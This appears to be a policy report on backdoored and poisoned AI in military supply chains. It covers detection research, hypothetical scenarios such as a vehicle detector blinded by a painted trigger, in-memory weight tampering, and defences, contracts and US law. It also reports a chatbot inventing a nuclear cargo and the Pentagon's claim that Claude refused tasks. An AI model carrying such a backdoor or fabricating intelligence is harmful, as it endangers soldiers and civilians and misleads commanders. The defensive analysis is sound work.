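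*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, examined what happens inside models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. Some internal signals distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Blocking certain other signals suppressed it. A repair that removes only the signals that best reveal a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

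Such signals could still help monitor a model in service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple tests of internal signals that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. It also cites a specialised form of training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training had failed to remove backdoors in the Sleeper Agents experiments. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes another way to remove unknown backdoors, using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

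Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They also want buyers to check where data and models came from, filter inputs and watch for unusual behaviour after deployment. They call for more research funding, which would go to their own field, but the gaps they list are real. TrojAI did not test audio models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, and its largest language models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

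## What a compromise could do in military use, and how likely it is

No scanner catches every backdoor, so an armed force could be using a compromised model without knowing it. The model does harm only when a person or another machine acts on its wrong answer, and there are usually several chances to catch the mistake first.

### A detector that misses vehicles

Suppose the public vision model behind the hypothetical army's detector has a backdoor that makes the detector miss vehicles marked with white crosses, and the enemy paints these crosses on its trucks. A drone films a column of the trucks on a road. The detector draws no boxes around them, so the ground station raises no alert and the shared map shows an empty road. A commander then sends a supply convoy down that road.

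The army bought the detector because its analysts cannot watch all its video. An analyst watching the video would probably see the trucks, but analysts mostly look at what the detector has already found. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US research organisation RAND, includes this division of labour in its scenario. It offers some protection when the detector marks a friendly truck as an enemy one, because an analyst sees the picture before anyone fires, but none when the detector misses a truck, because no analyst sees that picture.

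Time pressure weakens the review of detections too. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite images, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding a language model to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. At that rate, fifty analysts working eight-hour shifts would have less than five minutes per target.

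A second sensor is a better defence against missed vehicles. Radar does not respond to a painted pattern, and a radio receiver may pick up a truck's transmissions. But if the army points its radar only where the camera has found something, the radar will not scan the trucks the camera missed. The two sensors can also fail together if the same subcontractor labelled the training data for both.

Badly designed software can waste the advantage of several sensors. Zhang and colleagues describe an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but two of the three failed to detect the woman correctly as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements,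 which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

### An intelligence summary that is wrong

In spring 2026, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, relaying CNN's reporting, says that an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot to assess the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public data and invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components. The analyst didn't check the answer and used AI again to turn it into a standard briefing. Commanders trusted the official format and approved the operation. Armed personnel were preparing to board when a last-minute intervention stopped them. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* says nobody has suggested that the incident involved tampering.

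A compromised model's answer could follow the same path to a commander. The analyst could have caught the invention by comparing it with the manifest and the intercepts. Omissions are harder to catch. If a model summarises 300 reports and leaves out the four about a troop movement, somebody has to read all 300 to notice. Checking the summary with a different model could help, unless both models came from the same base model. A human expert is not a fully independent check either, because analysts and language models both learn from public sources such as Wikipedia. Hershkovitz warns that if somebody corrupts those sources, people and machines may make the same mistake.

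When a model estimates a probability, users may have no document to check it against. Eclypsium, an American security company, altered a model's weights in a running server's memory, which greatly increased the probability the model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to Scripps News, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing. But the attacker needs network access to components that help run the server, and certain protections must be off. Nvidia, which made the platform, said the industry already knew of such scenarios.

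### A supply forecast that runs low

Suppose the hypothetical army uses about 1,000 air filters a month and orders whatever a forecasting model predicts. Somebody has altered the past records used to train the model, so it predicts 950. The monthly shortfall of 50 would use up a reserve of 600 filters in a year. If monthly use typically varies by about 100, a shortfall of 50 in any one month looks like chance. Even after twelve months, the average shortfall would be only about 1.7 times the typical chance error in a twelve-month average (100/√12 ≈ 29), which is suspicious but not conclusive.

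A storekeeper who counts the filters would see the reserve shrinking and could order more without knowing the cause. There are months to do this, so a wrong forecast is easier to correct than a missed truck. The check fails if the storekeeper takes the count from the same software. It may also come too late if war breaks out in the tenth month, when only 100 spare filters remain and use doubles.

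Hershkovitz expects attackers to favour slow losses like these because they resemble "natural drift", the gradual decline of a model as conditions change. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the AI in American defence logistics is largely undefended against the methods that the Russian hacking group Sandworm used on Ukraine's power grid. The article argues by analogy, but an attack on a power grid causes a sudden blackout, which is easy to distinguish from drift.

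### Many units failing at once

If a drone's camera breaks, the army can send another drone, but this does not help against a backdoor if both drones carry the same model weights. If three such drones fly over a road and none detects a truck, the commander may think that three independent checks have found the road empty. But the same backdoor can make all three miss the truck, so the extra flights add little information, as with two detectors built on one vision model.

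Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, in which one flaw affects organisations that are otherwise independent. Hershkovitz warns that a single contaminated resource could affect surveillance, cyber defence and emergency response at once. That is plausible for a widely used software package or language model, but less so for a vision model, because software that detects network intruders doesn't need one.

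Recovery can be quick once somebody knows about the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks and installing new software would take hours, although drones that get updates only at a depot would wait much longer. The time it takes to notice the attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

### Sound systems that nobody trusts

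An enemy could also do damage by falsely claiming to have compromised a system. Hershkovitz argues that suspicion alone could make commanders decide more slowly, overrule their AI tools or stop using them, but does not measure this effect.

Suppose a sound detector finds 99% of trucks, and a compromised one finds 5% of trucks that carry the trigger. Without the detector, analysts can watch only a fifth of the video and find 20% of the trucks. If p is the probability that the detector is compromised, and every enemy truck carries the trigger, the share it can be expected to find is

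0.99 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p

This stays above 20% until p reaches about 84%. A commander who only wants to find as many trucks as possible should therefore keep using the detector even if it is probably compromised. One who relies on it to declare a road safe should stop using it at a much lower p, because a single missed column could destroy a convoy.

Units can abandon equipment without any formal decision. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, describes units that left their Shadow drones behind on combat deployments because they had more reliable aircraft. The Shadow was ageing and nobody suspected tampering, so the units were probably right to leave it behind. But the Army continued the programme until 2025, which suggests headquarters may be slow to react when soldiers stop trusting a system.

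### The RAND and INSS assessments

Hershkovitz, writing for the Israeli institute INSS, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and advises officials to assume some of it will happen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

When the RAND team digitally edited images to include patterns designed to confuse detectors, three detectors found almost nothing. The team also attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. These patterns stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. To work at the distances from which military aircraft watch, the patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields.

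Tests on other sensors gave similar results. Simulated reflectors placed on vehicles cut a radar detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. In a test of software that identifies speakers, a sophisticated attack on the voice recordings reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while lowering the recordings' sampling rate reduced it to 32%. An enemy may therefore get more from simple tricks. Steckler recalls US Marines who fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

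RAND and INSS disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they assessed different attacks. RAND tested ways to fool an honestly trained model by changing what its sensors pick up, while INSS focuses on corruption of the model or its data. RAND left out attacks from inside a military network, partly because an attacker would have to break in first and could then do more destructive things. A supply chain attacker does not need to break in, because the army installs the compromised component itself.

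An attacker who controls the training can also choose a trigger that is easy to recognise, or do without a trigger by mislabelling a whole type of truck. RAND's finding about distance still matters for painted marks. If a seven-metre truck is 35 pixels long, a one-metre cross on it is 5 pixels wide, and only 2 or 3 pixels wide from twice as far away.

Another of RAND's reassurances rests on a doubtful assumption. RAND calculated that even if an attack hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find it every 3.3 seconds on average, which is often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a backdoor that works in one will probably work in the next.

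The INSS memorandum's evidence on military systems is thin. It cites the RAND study to support its claim that poisoned data could make detectors miss enemy forces, but RAND did not test poisoning and doubted most of the attacks it did test. The memorandum also repeatedly cites the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, which proposes poisoning the military AI of America's rivals. That article is evidence that people in American military circles have thought about such an attack, but not that it would work.

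Later assessments have mostly stressed ordinary computer security. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. Smith and Ingram warned in 2025 that attacks described in academic papers may fail in real-world conditions. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British Foreign Office, discusses the consequences of attacks for escalation, trust and attribution, which it considers neglected.

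### What the public record contains

A web search and a news search in October 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of anyone compromising a fielded military AI system through its training data or weights. The searches did not cover incident databases or government audits, which might contain one.

The evidence reviewed here consists of warnings, experiments and civilian incidents. All four of Hershkovitz's main cases are civilian, and ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* illustrates the danger with laboratory work and the Pravda network. A 2022 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute says poisoning is "not theoretical", citing an algorithm that mistook turtles for rifles. But as Zhang and colleagues describe it, that experiment used a 3D-printed turtle with a special pattern to fool a model that had already been trained, so it was not poisoning. A US Army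 official named Swanson told Breaking Defense (2024) that the Army was spending most of its time on the uses of AI where poisoned data or Trojans would do the most damage, which shows concern but does not confirm an attack.

The lack of confirmed cases is little help in judging whether compromises are common or rare. If armed forces noticed one compromise in ten and disclosed one in five of those, each compromise would have a 2% chance of becoming public. These rates are invented to illustrate how many compromises could stay hidden.

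| Actual compromises | Chance that none is publicly known |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

On these assumptions, 100 compromises would be unlikely given the public record, but ten would be very hard to tell from none. The record is also no evidence that such attacks are already happening, because it would look the same if nobody had ever tried one.

### Access, effect and timing

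Getting into the supply chain is the best-documented step of a compromise. Attackers have taken over real software packages and their maintainers' accounts, and researchers have bought web addresses from which they could have poisoned public datasets. As for motive, Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data.

Making a compromise work is harder. Laboratory backdoors are often reliable, but a real one has to survive the integrator's fine-tuning and work through the army's cameras. The attacker may also not know which model the army will choose. In a small RAND experiment, attackers who knew neither an image classifier's design nor its training data still cut its accuracy from 73% to 18%, compared with 8% for attackers who had a perfect copy. But these attacks altered digital images, which avoided the difficulties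 that defeated the patterns on the Jeep.

Timing the effect is probably the attacker's hardest task. If an integrator has a 50% chance each year of switching to another base model, a backdoor has only a one-in-eight chance of still being in service after three years. Testing the trigger on the enemy's working system could reveal the backdoor. A backdoor in a public model can also spread to systems the attacker did not mean to harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that an attempt to fool a targeting system could lead to civilian deaths or escalation, which might deter a cautious government.

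Hershkovitz suggests that an attacker could solve the timing problem with a trigger that occurs only in war, such as a particular pattern of radio interference. The attacker would then not need to send a signal, but would have to predict wartime conditions when planting the backdoor, perhaps years in advance.

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting access, then a 20% chance of producing a working effect, and then a 10% chance that the effect comes when wanted. The chance of all three is 1%. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 18%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a patient state with many possible targets has better odds than any single attempt suggests.

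Ordinary error is still the more likely cause of any particular failure. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Faulty records can be deadly even without a faulty model. Business Today, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a US missile strike that killed more than 150 civilians at a school in Minab, Iran. Years earlier, an analyst had noted that the former naval site was now a school, but the note was in software that nobody had connected to the main target database.

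A compromise is rarer than ordinary error, but an enemy can concentrate its effect on one day. A detector that misses 1% of trucks by accident will miss about one in a column of 100. A backdoor that works 95% of the time would hide about 95 of them, as many as the detector would normally miss among 9,500 trucks.

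## Checks, contracts and laws meant to reduce the risk

Many of the same precautions work against both ordinary errors and hostile changes, which helps because an army can seldom tell which it is facing. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies recommend using several technical checks together. Each check misses some failures, so the army needs to know which ones could still get past all of them.

### Checks on training data

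Provenance records are only useful if somebody starts them when the data is collected. For the hypothetical army's detector, they can expose odd patterns of work. At ten seconds a picture, one person can label about 2,900 pictures in an eight-hour shift, so if an account enters 9,000 in that time, several people or a program are probably using it. The records would not expose a bribed labeller who works at a normal speed. They would also show nothing wrong with a genuine satellite picture of a truck that the enemy had repainted.

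The agencies advise developers to quarantine outside data by keeping it on an isolated computer until they have tested it. Software can scan it there for malicious files and known signs of poisoning, and engineers can look for duplicates or missing conditions, such as snow. Text needs a further check, because a language model may process a sentence in its data as an instruction. Quarantine protects the integrator's other computers well, but it does little against a correctly labelled picture of a truck with a white cross on its roof, because the picture contains nothing a scanner would flag as harmful.

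Developers can also train several models on different data and compare their answers. Suppose a bribed labeller has labelled 250 trucks with white crosses as cars. The integrator divides its million pictures into five groups of 200,000, putting all of each labeller's pictures in the same group, and trains a detector on each group. Only one detector learns from the false labels. The other four will probably recognise the trucks, so their answers will conflict with the labels, and a person can review the conflicts.

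If 3.3% of the labels are also wrong by accident, and the comparison finds every wrong label, the reviewers will get about 33,250 pictures. Checking them would take about 92 hours. Roughly one in 133 would be a deliberate change, compared with one in 4,000 in a random sample. In practice the reviewers would get more pictures, because the detectors also flag some correct labels.

Keeping each labeller's work in one group matters because a random split would put about 50 of the altered pictures in each group, and nobody knows whether 50 would be enough to plant the backdoor in all five detectors. The comparison also fails if all five start from the same compromised vision model. NCSC-NZ and its partners accept that the method is complex and may not be worth the resources for less risky systems.

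### Checks on models and software

A file format that stores only weights stops hidden instructions from running when an engineer loads the model. But the weights can still contain pieces of a malicious program, which other code later reassembles and runs. The agencies call this stegomalware, and ordinary antivirus software may not scan for it. Fine-tuning the model or removing some of its weights can break up the hidden program, though the model often performs somewhat worse afterward. A backdoor may survive these changes, or may work only after the model is compressed.

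Digital signatures reveal whether somebody has swapped a file since the integrator approved it, but not whether the file was already bad. The agencies suggest combining them with a registry of the exact model versions that an organisation has tested and approved. If the drones can load only those versions, a well-meaning engineer can't install an untested update in the field, but every new version has to wait for a test.

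An integrator can build each ordinary software package from its public code instead of downloading the finished product. This would have left out the lines that activated the XZ Utils backdoor, but not if the attacker had also put them in the public code.

Limiting each program's permissions reduces the damage from compromised software that other checks miss. An image decoder needs to read pictures, but it does not need to read passwords or contact an outside server. With those permissions blocked, a compromised decoder could not steal keys as the false PyTorch package did. It could still alter pictures before they reach the detector, because it needs access to them to work.

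### A bill of materials for the vehicle detector

A bill of materials helps most when somebody discovers a bad component. Suppose the army runs 300 systems and learns that a common package contains a backdoor. If engineers need two days to examine each system, they will spend 600 working days looking for it. With an accurate bill for every system, they can search the lists in minutes. The bills would also show the army and its allied navy that their detectors share a vision model.

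AI bills of materials are still developing. NCSC-NZ and its partners say these bills should list a model's training data sources and known limitations. A thorough one for the vehicle detector might look like this.

| Component | What the bill would list | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Sources, dates, licences and hashes | Changes made before publication |
| Labels | The labelling firm, its instructions and its workers' accounts | Firms further down the chain, and the people behind the accounts |
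| Synthetic pictures | The program and the digital vehicles it used | Who built the digital vehicles |
| Public vision model | Publisher, version, hash and stated data sources | The actual pictures, and any older model it came from |
| The 200 packages | Names, versions, suppliers and hashes | Who maintains each package, and the tools used to build it |
| Version on the drone | The compression tool and its settings | Faults that appear only after compression |
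| Known limitations | Few pictures of snow, for example | Weaknesses nobody has tested for |

Most of these gaps exist because a supplier can list only what it knows. If the labelling subcontractor has passed work to a firm abroad without telling the integrator, the integrator's bill of materials will be wrong even though the integrator was honest. A complete bill is also sensitive, because an enemy could use it to learn which 200 packages to attack.

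A software bill of materials does not show whether the components it lists are sound. Every package could be correctly named and up to date, and one could still contain a backdoor that nobody has found.

### Monitoring and going back to an earlier version

Once the detector is in service, the army can monitor its inputs and outputs for anything unusual. This works best for sudden changes that affect many pictures, such as a surge of false alarms after an update. A missed column is much harder to notice, because it looks like an empty road. Suppose the detector normally finds an average of four vehicles an hour on each of 50 roads, and that they arrive independently. The chance of an hour with none is

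e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%.

Fifty roads over 24 hours give 1,200 road-hours, so an alarm for every empty hour would go off about 22 times a day even when nothing was wrong.

Analysts could instead watch a random 1% of the video in which the detector found nothing, which would give them a 1% chance of seeing any particular missed column. If the enemy hid 100 columns over several months, the chance of seeing at least one would rise to about 63%. Monitoring is therefore more likely to expose a long deception than to prevent a surprise attack.

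After finding a fault, the army may want to reinstall an earlier version. This works well if a recent update caused the problem and somebody has kept the old weights, packages and settings together. It does not remove a backdoor that has been in the vision model since the first version. The army also can't tell how far back to go unless it knows when the tampering began. An old version may also have security flaws that later versions fixed, and it will not recognise vehicles that appeared after its training. With a hosted model, the army can go back only if the supplier still offers the earlier version.

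### What a buyer can demand by contract

An army has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids, because safeguards are difficult to add to a finished product. The contract then specifies what the supplier has to deliver and prove, and who is responsible if something fails.

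A requirement that the detector be "reliable" would be hard to enforce. Suppose the contract instead allows it to miss 2% of trucks, and the army tests it on 1,000 trucks in pictures the integrator has never seen. A detector that exactly meets the standard will miss 20 on average, but by chance it will miss more than 20 about 44% of the time. If the army accepts up to 28 misses, it will wrongly reject such a detector only about 3% of the time, and it will wrongly accept one that misses 4% of trucks about 3% of the time. Both sides need to agree on these figures in advance, or they will argue about whether 23 misses is a failure.

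Contracts can also give buyers a right to audit the supplier, and Goussac and Boulanin suggest requiring the documents that a government needs for its legal review. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. It is less clear whether a vehicle detector counts as one of these, or when an update makes it "new". A contract can avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring a new assessment whenever the system changes substantially.

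For that to work, the supplier has to report changes. The integrator might have to give notice before it switches to another vision model, hires a different labelling firm or changes how it compresses the weights. A hosted service needs stricter terms, such as a promise to keep the old model running while the army tests its replacement. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend terms on continuity and on whether a supplier may train its models on the customer's data. They also want suppliers at every level to report security incidents as soon as they discover them.

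Like inspection rights, these duties bind subcontractors only if each firm in the chain writes them into its own contracts. The army can require the integrator to pass them on and to name everyone who handles the data. It cannot impose such terms on the publisher of the public vision model, so it can only inspect that model, replace it or accept the risk.

Contract penalties also offer limited protection. A small integrator might owe the army compensation for a destroyed convoy but be unable to pay it, and compensation would not bring back the soldiers who died. A right to inspect the training data labels beforehand is therefore more useful than a large penalty afterwards.

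### Suppliers' objections

Technology companies say such demands make military work slow and expensive. Goussac and Boulanin report that representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months to develop. Military purchasing can take years. Technology companies also argue that heavy procedures discourage firms from selling to armed forces, which would leave militaries with fewer suppliers.

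The objection about speed is persuasive for some checks but not others. If an army takes a month to test each version and the integrator produces one every two weeks, the army will never catch up unless it tests less or takes fewer versions. But a computer can record hashes and package names every time it builds the product, so a company that says it cannot list its packages quickly probably does not know what they are.

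Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a labelling method or a training set may be much of what a company has to sell. An independent laboratory could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and give the army only its findings. Goussac and Boulanin consider outside evaluators a reasonable alternative to in-house experts. But the army would then have to trust the laboratory, and a laboratory that earns most of its income from suppliers may be reluctant to fail their products.

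Governments can save suppliers money by publishing clear requirements, because companies can then design for them from the start instead of rebuilding a product later. Small firms would still find it harder to pay for audits than a large company like Palantir would, so strict rules could reduce the number of suppliers and make the remaining ones harder to replace.

### The US law for fiscal 2026

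The US Congress sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal 2026 version took effect on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide AI security policy. The policy has to cover supply chain attacks, tampering with models and malicious code in model files, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

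Section 1512 also called for a review of how well the department's existing practices work, with a report to the two Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. Including unauthorised software is sensible, because a bill of materials for approved systems would not list a chatbot that an analyst uses without permission.

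U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys. The framework must cover data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft, and it applies to training data and weights as well as software. The department must then change its purchasing rules so that contractors follow the framework, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. The framework should build on existing standards, including the certification scheme the department already uses to check contractors' computer security.

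Section 1513 defines a "covered entity" as one that has a contract or other agreement with the department. The integrator would clearly qualify, but a labelling firm that deals only with the integrator apparently would not, even though the framework has to protect the labels it produces. The new purchasing rules could close this gap by making contractors pass the duties on to their subcontractors.

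The law also reflects suppliers' complaints about speed. The Secretary must weigh the security benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. This gives the Secretary a lot of freedom to adopt a weak framework. Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework and asked only for a progress report within 180 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) dates from April, before any of these deadlines, so it does not cover whether the department met them. The public might not learn of a missed deadline for some time, since neither section requires the department to publish its reports. The overview also describes section 1533, which requires a new team to develop common standards for assessing AI models, and section 6601, which requires the National Security Agency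 to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage.

In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced another bill, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on the department's "secure and accountable use" of AI. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### The exclusion of DeepSeek

Congress has also banned AI from some suppliers. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* gave the department 30 days to order the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. The ban extends to companies that High Flyer supports or in which it owns at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department. The law firm Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the ban to an earlier one on telecommunications equipment associated with the Chinese company Huawei.

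The ban in the text of section 1532 is narrower than the Congressional Research Service's description, which says it covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. The Secretary only has to "consider" excluding other companies that are based in those countries or are on certain US government lists, so section 1532 itself does not ban a model from Alibaba, for example. The Secretary can also allow exceptions for research, testing, counter-terrorism and essential missions.

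A ban that names a company is easy to apply and does not depend on finding a backdoor, but a contractor can get around it by accident. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any successor, but does not mention a model that another company has fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights and renamed. Even if the ban applies to such a model, a contractor needs to know where the weights came from to obey it.

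### Britain's approach, and what is known of China's

Britain has put more emphasis on testing. Goussac and Boulanin describe a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, under which each part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. In November 2025 the ministry began trialling its AI Model Arena, which it developed with the British company Advai. The Arena tests competing models against the ministry's own standards for performance, reliability, robustness and security, so buyers no longer have to rely on each supplier's choice of test. It would help expose a detector that performs badly in snow, but it is no more likely than other tests to include an attacker's secret trigger.

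The British defence ministry also wants to move quickly. Its 2024 purchasing model limits digital programmes to three years and favours fielding a basic version quickly, then improving it. Goussac and Boulanin note that the ministry does not explain in the model how its commitments on responsible AI fit into this process.

Their study contains much less about China. It describes a Chinese strategy of attacking weak points in American systems, including communication links and logistical supply chains, but not how the Chinese armed forces check their own AI suppliers. Those forces face some of the same problems, as the researchers who built a military chatbot on Meta's model showed.

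### The Anthropic case

The best-known use of US supply chain law against an AI company arose from a dispute over how the military could use its models, not from a suspected backdoor. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic would not accept their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he signed the formal decision four days later, on 3 March 2026. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

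The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a model whose supplier may refuse a lawful military task. Its Emil Michael repeated this argument on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news about the interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He said that because the department's suppliers include weapons developers, a product they cannot use for their work is a supply chain risk. The restrictions he described are broader than the two in MeriTalk's account of the dispute.

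Anthropic argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety and misapplied laws meant for hostile foreign actors. It also disputes that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option. The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, whereas a designation also prevents contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon can reply that a refusal would be just as dangerous if the model were inside a contractor's product.

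Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Law | Court | Result | Must the supplier have a bad motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10, the US code on the armed forces | Federal district court in California | August 2026: designation unlawful | Yes |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 | No, according to the majority |

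The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The appeals court in Washington instead considered whether Hegseth's decision under the 2018 law was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority accepted the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that the 2018 law, too, required malicious intent.

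The majority also relied on the company's ability to influence its models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, a government version of Claude, after deployment. The judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates. The firm adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals cited in the ruling. The court's reasoning about training and updates would apply to almost any company that supplies a model, so the refusals and the dispute over terms set Anthropic apart.

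On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, saying that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before completing the required review and that companies might now hesitate to build safeguards into their models. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

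The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

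The government has to prove something different on this legal ground than in a sabotage case, which would need evidence that somebody had secretly changed a model or planned to. In this dispute, the limits were in Anthropic's terms, and both sides knew about them. Steptoe notes that the appeals court did not disagree with the California judge's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. Scanning for backdoors would not have settled the dispute, but tests on realistic military tasks could have shown the department in advance which requests Claude would refuse.

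The case also showed how long it takes to remove a model that people already use. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says that the Pentagon continued to use Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In November, Michael said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Some officials may still want Anthropic's technology for other purposes. In May, Michael had described Mythos, the company's model for finding and fixing security flaws, as a separate national security matter. The former officials cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as a reason not to exclude the company.

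Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption while the designation stands. For example, a contractor may have bought a subcontractor's document-search tool that sends queries to Claude, without either firm having told the Pentagon. Unless somebody recorded which model the tool uses, the contractor cannot be sure it is complying with the ban.
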